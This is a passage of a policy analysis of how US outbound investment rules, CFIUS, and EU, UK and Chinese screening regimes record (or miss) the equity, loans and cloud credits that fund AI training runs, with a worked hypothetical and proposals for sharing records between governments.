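American investors were much more active in Chinese AI before the programme existed. *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), a study by Weinstein and Luong for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 2015 to 2021. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 investments, about 17% of the investments in Chinese AI companies they identified. The deals with American participation raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the total.

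Americans supplied only part of the $40.2 billion. If an American fund pays $5 million in a $100 million round and Chinese investors pay the rest, the full $100 million is added to the total. Databases of venture deals often give the size of a round without each investor's contribution. A notification is better evidence of how much an American investor contributed because it records the value of that investor's own transaction.

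The study includes an average of 57 investments a year, the same as the current annual rate of notifications. But the notifications also cover chips, so Americans are probably reporting fewer AI deals each year than they made on average between 2015 and 2021.

American venture investment in China fell steeply before the rules. Reuters reported in August 2023, using PitchBook data, that it dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. Rhodium Group put the 2022 figure at $1.3 billion, the lowest in a decade. The two 2022 totals probably differ because of the same problem of counting whole rounds or only the American part. Both cover every sector, so they are indirect evidence about AI.

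Some of the firms that used to make these investments have also separated from their American owners. Sequoia Capital announced in 2023 that its Chinese business would become an independent firm, now called HSG, which later invested in Manus. As an independent Chinese manager, HSG usually does not have to report its funds' investments. American universities and pension funds may still have money in HSG's older funds, and the exception for commitments made before 2025 would cover that money.

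Notifications also record new deals, not existing ownership. ByteDance, which develops some of China's most widely used AI models, has said that global institutional investors, including the American firms General Atlantic and Susquehanna, own about 60% of it. They bought most of their stakes long before 2025. ByteDance can finance AI from the profits of a business they helped build without those investors having to report anything.

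### How Chinese developers pay for training

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the clearest example of a leading developer that grew without American venture capital. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer had already spent about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a computing cluster with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before the United States restricted their export. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise money and that its real difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips.

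DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, a week before Part 850 took effect. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3×10²⁴ operations.

This is in the middle of the range that Part 850 makes notifiable. If an American fund had bought shares in DeepSeek shortly afterwards, it would have had to report the purchase to the Treasury. But the money came from High-Flyer, DeepSeek's Chinese parent, which does not have to report funding its own subsidiary. Funding from another Chinese company or the Chinese state would not have required a report either.

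The $5.6 million excludes earlier experiments and is based on what the chips would have cost to rent. High-Flyer's much larger spending on hardware came years before the V3 run. Even if High-Flyer had been American, a form that recorded the use of proceeds at the time of a share purchase would have missed this spending, because High-Flyer was buying chips for its own use rather than shares in a developer.

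Large technology companies are another major source of funding. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It can pay for this with income from its online shopping and cloud businesses, by borrowing, or by selling listed shares, which Americans can usually buy without reporting the purchase. The money supports Alibaba's own models as well as customers such as Moonshot.

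The Chinese state has become more directly involved in financing AI. Zhipu announced more than 1 billion yuan of new investment in March 2025, with state-backed investors from Hangzhou among its funders. A national fund for AI investment started the same year with about 60 billion yuan. State investors are especially useful to Zhipu because it is on the Entity List, which prevents Americans from making covered investments in it.

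Notifications might capture little of the money behind Chinese training runs for two reasons. American investors may be using forms of finance that Part 850 doesn't cover, which would be a gap in the rules. Or the developers may no longer need American investors, which would leave the Treasury with little American money to find. The Treasury couldn't tell from notifications alone whether this or poor reporting explained the low totals.

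### Tracing one training run

A hypothetical training run paid for entirely by Americans shows what the rules miss even when all the money is American. Suppose a private developer in Shenzhen wants to train a model with 5×10²⁴ operations. This takes roughly 3.5 million chip-hours and costs about $6.9 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developer tells its investors what the money is for, and only the model's size brings it under Part 850.

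An American venture fund buys $3 million of new shares in the developer. Another $1.5 million comes from a foreign fund with a foreign manager and ten American limited partners. Each of the ten has committed $1.5 million to the fund, which invests a tenth of their money in the developer. An American credit fund lends the developer $1.5 million at a fixed rate. An American cloud provider gives it $900,000 in credits and receives no shares or warrants.

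| Source | Amount | Part 850, 5×10²⁴ operations | Part 850, 10²⁶ operations | Part 851 as proposed, either size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | $3.0 million | Allowed and reported | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Small limited-partner stakes | $1.5 million | Allowed, no report | Allowed, no report | Probably allowed, no report |
| Plain loan | $1.5 million | Allowed, no report | Allowed, no report | Allowed, no report |
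| Free cloud credits | $0.9 million | Allowed, no report | Allowed, no report | Allowed, no report |
| **Amount reported** | | **$3.0 million (43%)** | **None** | **None** |

The share purchase is notifiable because the model's training compute falls between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Each limited partner's commitment is below the $2 million limit, and the exception for limited partners applies whether the fund's purchase would be notifiable or prohibited for an American. The example uses a fund with several investments because the Treasury could treat investing in a vehicle set up only to buy the developer's shares as an indirect purchase of those shares. The loan gives the lender no share of profits and no right to appoint a director. The credits give the provider no interest in the developer.

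The 43% is a maximum. The Treasury would learn that a fund paid $3 million for shares in a company whose AI work is covered by the rules. It might not learn that the money funded this training run, how large the run was, or that Americans had supplied the other $3.9 million.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million at the same price. The four American contributions would cover 5% of that, and in this example Chinese investors provide the remaining $132 million. Part 850 would then prohibit the share purchase, but the other $3.9 million from Americans would stay legal and unreported. The Treasury might still have a record of the fund if the fund had bought shares earlier, when the developer trained smaller models and had no plans for this one.

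Part 851 would prohibit the share purchase at either size. The limited partners would probably keep their exception if they joined before the fund bought any covered companies, but perhaps not if they joined afterwards.

Small changes to the contracts would alter the result under Part 850 more than a change in the amount of money would, even if the developer rented the same chips for the same number of hours. If the cloud provider took a warrant in return for its credits, investors would report $3.9 million, or 57% of the cost of the smaller run. If the lender also took a share of profits, they would report $5.4 million, or 78%. If the developer were listed and sold the venture fund ordinary new shares on the terms of the original example, none of the $6.9 million would appear in a notification.

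## Screening in the EU, the UK and China, and US review of inward investment

A French or Emirati fund that buys shares in a Chinese AI developer usually has no duties under Part 850. If any government has a record of the purchase, it is probably the fund's home government or China's. The outbound rules also don't apply to a Qatari fund that buys shares in Anthropic, although CFIUS may be able to review the investment.

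### The EU's review of outward investment

The European Union has no outbound screening law. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025) asks the 27 member states to review their investors' deals abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies, but it is non-binding and doesn't ban any deals. The Commission explains that member states didn't systematically collect data on individual outward investments, so nobody could tell how large the risks were. It describes the review as a time-limited exercise to inform later policy.

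Its definition of AI is narrower than the one in Part 850. It covers generative systems that are trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, trained largely on biological data, or designed for biotechnology, space or defence. A warehouse robot that doesn't use generative AI falls outside this definition, but an American who invested in the robot's Chinese developer would have to report the investment under Part 850.

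The European review of investments in Chinese developers of ordinary commercial chatbots begins at 10²⁵ operations, the point at which American reports stop. If an American fund and a German fund invest together in such a developer, at most one of them will therefore appear in routine records, whatever the size of the developer's largest model.

The Commission, like the US Treasury, is more concerned with the transfer of know-how than with the money invested. Its recommendation covers mergers, joint ventures, new businesses abroad, transfers of assets such as intellectual property, and acquisitions that give the investor an effective part in management or control. It also covers venture capital that brings benefits like managerial help or access to talent, if the investor has expertise in one of the three technologies or has invested in it before. It leaves out non-controlling investments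 made only for a return, and a footnote excludes bank lending and underwriting.

Member states decide whether reporting by investors is mandatory or voluntary. Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025) notes that the recommendation doesn't specify whether states should review transactions before or after closing. States should gather information including the parties and their ultimate owners, the approximate value, the technology, any movement of key staff and any public funding the investor received. They don't have to ask how the target company will spend the money or how much compute it uses.

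The European review has two advantages over the American notifications. It goes back to 1 January 2021, so it can include stakes that investors bought before anyone was screening them. It is also country-neutral, so it can in principle cover a Dutch venture fund's investment in an American AI laboratory as well as in a Chinese one. However, the recommendation doesn't specify whether a 2021 investment counts if the company first trained a model above the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations two years later. GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model to pass that threshold.

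Member states sent interim reports in July 2025 and had until 30 June 2026 to send full ones, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Increased FDI scrutiny* gave the second half of 2026 as the expected publication date. The Commission does not appear to have published the results by mid-November, so outsiders don't know how many deals the states found or how many involved AI.

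The Commission has since focused more on inbound investment. Its December policy paper, *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), lists the outbound recommendation among its existing tools but announces no outbound screening law. The Commission does plan to work with financial supervisors to monitor portfolio investments (stakes too passive for inbound screening) in high-risk areas. In June, the *Joint statement by the European Parliament and the Commission* (2026) promised conditions on inbound investment in strategic sectors and didn't mention outbound investment. Dechert attributes the slow progress on outbound screening to investment policy remaining mainly a national matter.

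### How far the British act reaches

The United Kingdom has no separate outbound programme either. Parliament wrote the National Security and Investment Act 2021 mainly to control acquisitions of British businesses, but the act also lets the government review an acquisition of a foreign company that operates in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. The government could therefore review a British fund's purchase of 30% of the Hangzhou developer's shares if the developer sells access to its model in London, but not if it has no British business or customers.

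The government can also review acquisitions of assets, including software and intellectual property. In July 2022, in its first prohibition under the act, it blocked a University of Manchester licence that would have given a Chinese company vision-sensing technology but no British capital.

Buyers must notify the government when their stake in a company that does listed work in the UK crosses certain thresholds, the lowest of which is 25% of the shares or votes. AI is one of 17 listed sectors. The 2021 regulations define it as technology that perceives its environment through data, interprets the data and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. A company's AI work triggers compulsory notification if it concerns identifying or tracking people, objects or events, advanced robotics, or cyber security. There is no compute threshold for training runs.

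The UK government can review the purchase of a stake below 25% if it gives the buyer "material influence" over the company's policy. A British pension fund that pays £100 million for 3% of a Chinese developer, with no special rights, normally won't have that influence. The government also rarely reviews ordinary loans. British records therefore show who can influence a company but contain little information about who funds it.

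### China's controls in both directions

China reviews much more of its companies' investment abroad. Rules from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, have been in force since March 2018. They require companies to get approval for sensitive projects and usually to file or report other projects. The Ministry of Commerce runs a parallel system, and banks check the paperwork before money leaves the country.

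The NDRC's definition of an outward investment includes contributing assets, financing or guarantees to obtain ownership, control, management rights or other interests abroad. It doesn't define AI or set a compute threshold, because the rules apply across the economy. If the Hangzhou developer bought 60% of the Malaysian data-centre vehicle in the earlier example, the Chinese authorities would probably have a record of the purchase, even if the vehicle had no American shareholders to report it.

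China also monitors foreign money coming in. Since February 2023, Chinese companies that borrow abroad for more than a year have had to register the debt with the NDRC and explain how they will use the money. The requirement also covers borrowing through offshore entities they control. The Chinese government may therefore know about a large American loan to a Chinese AI developer even if the lender doesn't have to report it to the US Treasury. Chinese companies that list their shares abroad or in Hong Kong must also file with China's securities regulator.

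Other Chinese rules can stop a technology company from leaving the country. In 2020 China added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms, to its list of restricted technology exports, so a company that moves its engineers and software to Singapore may need an export licence. China can also review foreign takeovers of important information technology companies on security grounds, and it used such a review to prohibit Meta's acquisition of Manus. In January 2026, before the prohibition, the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine the deal under the rules on export control, technology exports and outward investment.

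The blocked acquisition may discourage founders from planning to move abroad, and foreign investors from expecting to profit from such moves. But one case doesn't establish how China would treat a small foreign stake in a developer that stayed in Beijing. The Chinese government has little reason to share with the United States whatever it has learned from these filings.

The most relevant rule elsewhere in Asia is Taiwan's, which generally requires Taiwanese investors to get permission from the Ministry of Economic Affairs to invest in a mainland Chinese company, although they can report small investments afterwards. The rule covers AI developers regardless of how much training compute they use. A Taiwanese purchase of the Hangzhou developer's private shares could therefore leave a record even if the developer had never trained a large model.

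### When CFIUS can review a stake in an American laboratory

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, meaning the power to decide important matters for it. A stake of 10% or less doesn't count as control if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment. Whether a larger stake counts depends on the investor's rights.

Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the foreign investor gets any of the following:

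- access to important technical information that isn't public;
- a board seat, an observer's seat or a right to nominate a director;
- a part in major decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

"Critical technologies" are mostly those subject to export controls, and only certain kinds of personal data count, such as health, location and biometric data about more than a million people. A large AI laboratory may well qualify on one of these grounds, but the rules don't define AI by purpose or training compute, so it doesn't qualify just because it trained a large model.

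Suppose a Gulf sovereign fund pays $1 billion for new shares in a private American laboratory worth $100 billion. It owns 1% and gets no special rights, so CFIUS can't review the purchase. CFIUS could review it if the fund also got an observer's seat on the board and the laboratory worked with critical technologies.

Most reviewable deals don't require a filing. The parties must file if a foreign government owns a large part of the investor and the investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. For the laboratory in the example, 25% of the votes would normally mean a stake worth about $25 billion. The parties must also file for some deals involving technology that would need a licence to be exported to the investor, if the investor gets control or one of the rights listed above.

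A foreign fund can also invest indirectly, as a limited partner in an American-managed venture fund. If it has no control or access to technical information, CFIUS usually cannot review its share of the venture fund's investments. CFIUS usually cannot review loans either, unless they carry equity-like rights, for which it uses almost the same test as Part 850.

According to Dechert, a recent rule lets CFIUS ask the parties to an unreported deal, and others, for information to determine whether the deal required a filing or raises security concerns. The rule also raised the standard maximum penalty from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, or the value of the deal if that is higher. CFIUS could use these powers to ask a laboratory about a suspicious investor, but they do not give it a register of every foreign shareholder.

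### Gulf money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that focuses on AI, took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. In December 2024, xAI named MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Oman Investment Authority and the Saudi firm Kingdom Holding among the investors in its $6 billion round. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX co-led the company's $30 billion round in February 2026.

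The companies announced these names and totals. They generally didn't say how much each Gulf investor paid or what rights it received, and CFIUS keeps its cases confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CFIUS reviewed the investments, decided they were outside its authority or never received a filing.

xAI released Grok 4 seven months after announcing its $6 billion round. Epoch AI estimates that training the model cost $490 million, about 8% of that sum. The Gulf investors probably helped to fund a company that was preparing one of the largest known training runs. But xAI also had other investors and debts, so the round doesn't show that Gulf money paid for Grok 4.

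Even the exact size of an investment can be a poor guide to how much influence the investor gains or how much computing the money funds. In 2024, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money went to FTX's estate for its creditors, not to Anthropic, so it did not directly pay for any of Anthropic's chips. The shares carried no voting rights, so the buyer gained an economic interest but no direct influence over the company.

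A passive stake can also become more sensitive after the purchase. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. After SpaceX took over xAI, Humain's stake became shares in a company that makes export-controlled rockets. Humain's ownership alone still wouldn't trigger a review, but a board seat or access to technical information could now trigger one, even if the role or information had nothing to do with AI.

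### Faster review for known investors

The US Treasury has been developing a Known Investor Program to speed up CFIUS reviews for frequent foreign investors. Its request for comments in the Federal Register (2026) describes a voluntary questionnaire that investors would answer before filing a particular deal. CFIUS would check in advance how independent the investors were from foreign adversaries. Participation wouldn't guarantee approval. The Treasury was already testing the questionnaire with some of the most frequent filers.

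The proposed criteria favor investors that have already filed with CFIUS. An investor would need to have submitted at least three deals in the past three years and expect to submit another within 12 months. The Treasury would exclude investors with certain recent violations and those on specified US sanctions and military lists. A sovereign fund that regularly buys control of American companies could qualify, but one that takes only passive stakes outside CFIUS's jurisdiction might not have enough filings.

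CFIUS could still learn more about a fund's owners and other investments from the questionnaire. But the draft definition of a "portfolio company" only covers companies in which an investor holds at least 5% of the votes or the economic interest. Anthropic's February 2026 round valued it at $380 billion, so 5% would have been worth $19 billion, and a $5 billion stake would have fallen well below the threshold. The definition makes sense for assessing an investor's influence, but it would miss very large investments in a company this valuable.

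The information would also stay confidential, with limited exceptions. Funds probably wouldn't answer candidly without that protection, since the programme is voluntary and they wouldn't want rivals to learn their plans. The Treasury designed the programme to speed up reviews, so it would be unfair to judge it by how well it traces AI finance.

### The regimes by form of money

Each entry gives the usual result for a deal in which the company and its work meet the regime's tests. Under the outbound regimes, the investor is from the country in the heading, while CFIUS covers foreign investors in American companies.

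| Form of money | US outbound (Part 850) | EU recommendation | UK act | China's outward rules | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity that gives control | Report or prohibition | Review | Review, with compulsory notification in some cases | Approval, filing or report | Review possible |
| Small minority stake | Report or prohibition if private; usually excepted if listed | Only with a management role or venture support | Only with material influence | Usually a filing, with separate rules for portfolio securities | Only with extra rights in a sensitive business |
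| Stake in a foreign or US fund | Report or prohibition if the fund buys a covered company, with exceptions | Usually outside if passive | Usually outside | Approval for some funds without a specific project | Usually outside if passive and the manager is American |
| Plain debt | Outside | Bank loans outside; others probably outside | Usually outside | Foreign-exchange controls | Usually outside |
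| Cloud credits without shares | Outside | Usually outside | Outside | Usually outside | Outside |

If the cloud provider receives shares for its credits, the relevant equity row applies instead. Under Part 851, the AI reporting requirements in the first column would become prohibitions.

The similarity of the last two rows matters more for tracing than the differences above them. If Part 850 misses a loan, combining its records with those of Europe, Britain and CFIUS will usually not reveal it. The Chinese authorities might have the loan in their foreign-debt records, but they are the least likely to share that information.

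### Joining the records

Governments could still learn something by combining their records on equity investments. Suppose a Chinese company sells a generative model, trained with 5×10²³ operations, that helps biotechnology researchers read scientific papers. A Luxembourg fund with a Californian manager buys $20 million of new shares in the company and also provides managerial help.

Under Part 850, the fund is a controlled foreign entity, so its American manager reports the $20 million to the Treasury. Luxembourg could record the same purchase as a European investment in generative AI for biotechnology. Adding the two records would give a total of $40 million, although the company received $20 million. If most of the fund's limited partners were Japanese, calling the $20 million American or European would also be misleading.

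A shared database would therefore need an identifier for each deal as well as each company. Companies in mainland China have an 18-character registration code, which could help officials match records that spell a company's name differently in English. An offshore parent doesn't have this code, so officials would also need its local registration number. They would also have to record whether the shares were newly issued, who managed the fund and where its investors came from.

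The EU's inbound screening shows that governments can exchange information about individual deals. When a national authority formally screens an investment under the scheme, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. A&O Shearman's *FDI Screening Reaches EU-wide Coverage As Cooperation Activity Hits Record High* (2026) counts 667 such notifications in 2025, up from 477 the year before. More than a quarter involved deals under review in two or more member states, so officials already have to match cases across borders.

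That system covers investment into the EU, and its members share a legal framework. A new regulation will make the framework more uniform from January 2028 by requiring every member state to screen investments in a common list of technologies, including AI. No equivalent law requires the United States, Britain and the EU to use the same categories for outward deals. A less ambitious arrangement could start by asking each government what it knows about one AI developer's funding.

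Confidentiality makes it difficult, but not impossible, for governments to share this information. The US outbound rules and the CFIUS statute allow some information to be shared with allied governments for national security purposes, and the British act allows disclosure to foreign authorities for specified purposes. The European Commission tells member states to protect and, where necessary, classify the data they share. These provisions are better suited to investigating a particular company than to routinely transferring every record.

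Public access is much less likely. The European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025), which covers inbound screening, calls transparency on individual transactions "neither possible nor appropriate" because of the security interests involved. Governments could instead publish joint totals, such as the new equity invested in Chinese AI developers each year. They would have to withhold totals based on very few deals, since a total for two deals might let each investor work out what the other had paid.

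### Proposals for allied coordination

G7 leaders said in 2023 that measures on outbound investment could complement their existing controls on exports and inbound investment. The COINS Act encourages US agencies to help allies develop similar programmes, according to Skadden. The European Commission wants closer cooperation on economic security through the G7 and other forums, including coordinated use of existing tools. None of these steps commits the governments to a common outbound rule or a joint database.

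A joint prohibition would make it harder for Chinese developers to replace American investors with European ones, and joint reporting would at least let governments see when they did. But a G7 agreement would not cover investors in the Gulf or China.

Technology Industries of Sweden, a trade association, argues in *An effective and rational framework for regulating outbound investments* (2026) that the EU hasn't decided whether it wants to prevent technology leaks, keep investment in Europe or slow strategic rivals. If the aim is to prevent leaks, the association says, rules should cover transfers of sensitive technology and leave flows of pure capital unrestricted.

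A French pension fund that buys passive shares in a Chinese developer doesn't necessarily give it any French technology. That is a good objection to an investment ban whose only purpose is to stop technology leaks. But the Commission also recommends assessing whether European investment speeds up the development of technologies that could threaten European security, which it can do without transferring any know-how. The objection also doesn't settle whether investors should report these investments.

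The association's practical complaints apply to reporting too. It fears 27 different national systems and wants a single EU regulation, preferably with one filing portal, strict confidentiality and disclosure only of necessary data. Common forms would help with joining records by making duplicate deals easier to find. But a common portal would hold commercially valuable information about many companies, so a security failure would do more damage than the loss of one ministry's files.

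Its proposal to exempt or fast-track deals with partner countries is harder to reconcile with tracing. An exemption would spare a Dutch investor in an American laboratory some paperwork, and the security risk is probably lower than for a deal in China. But European money in American frontier developers would then go unrecorded, and it is a large part of what the EU's country-neutral review can record and the US outbound rules can't. Requiring a short report on large purchases of new shares would preserve that information without delaying the deal.

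Technology Industries of Sweden also warns that other countries might retaliate by restricting technology that Europe needs, and cites China's export controls on rare earths. Confidential reporting gives a foreign government less reason to retaliate than a ban does. Reporting might still discourage Chinese companies from taking European money, particularly if they expected it to lead to a ban.

Coordination would require officials to compare definitions, match companies and answer requests from abroad. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the US outbound programme, but Skadden reported in January 2026 that the Treasury's budget request for it was less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven people. The programme's staff also have to write and enforce the US rules. A trial covering a few large AI developers would be more realistic than a joint register of every deal, and it would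 show how many duplicate and missing records the governments have before they ask investors for more information.
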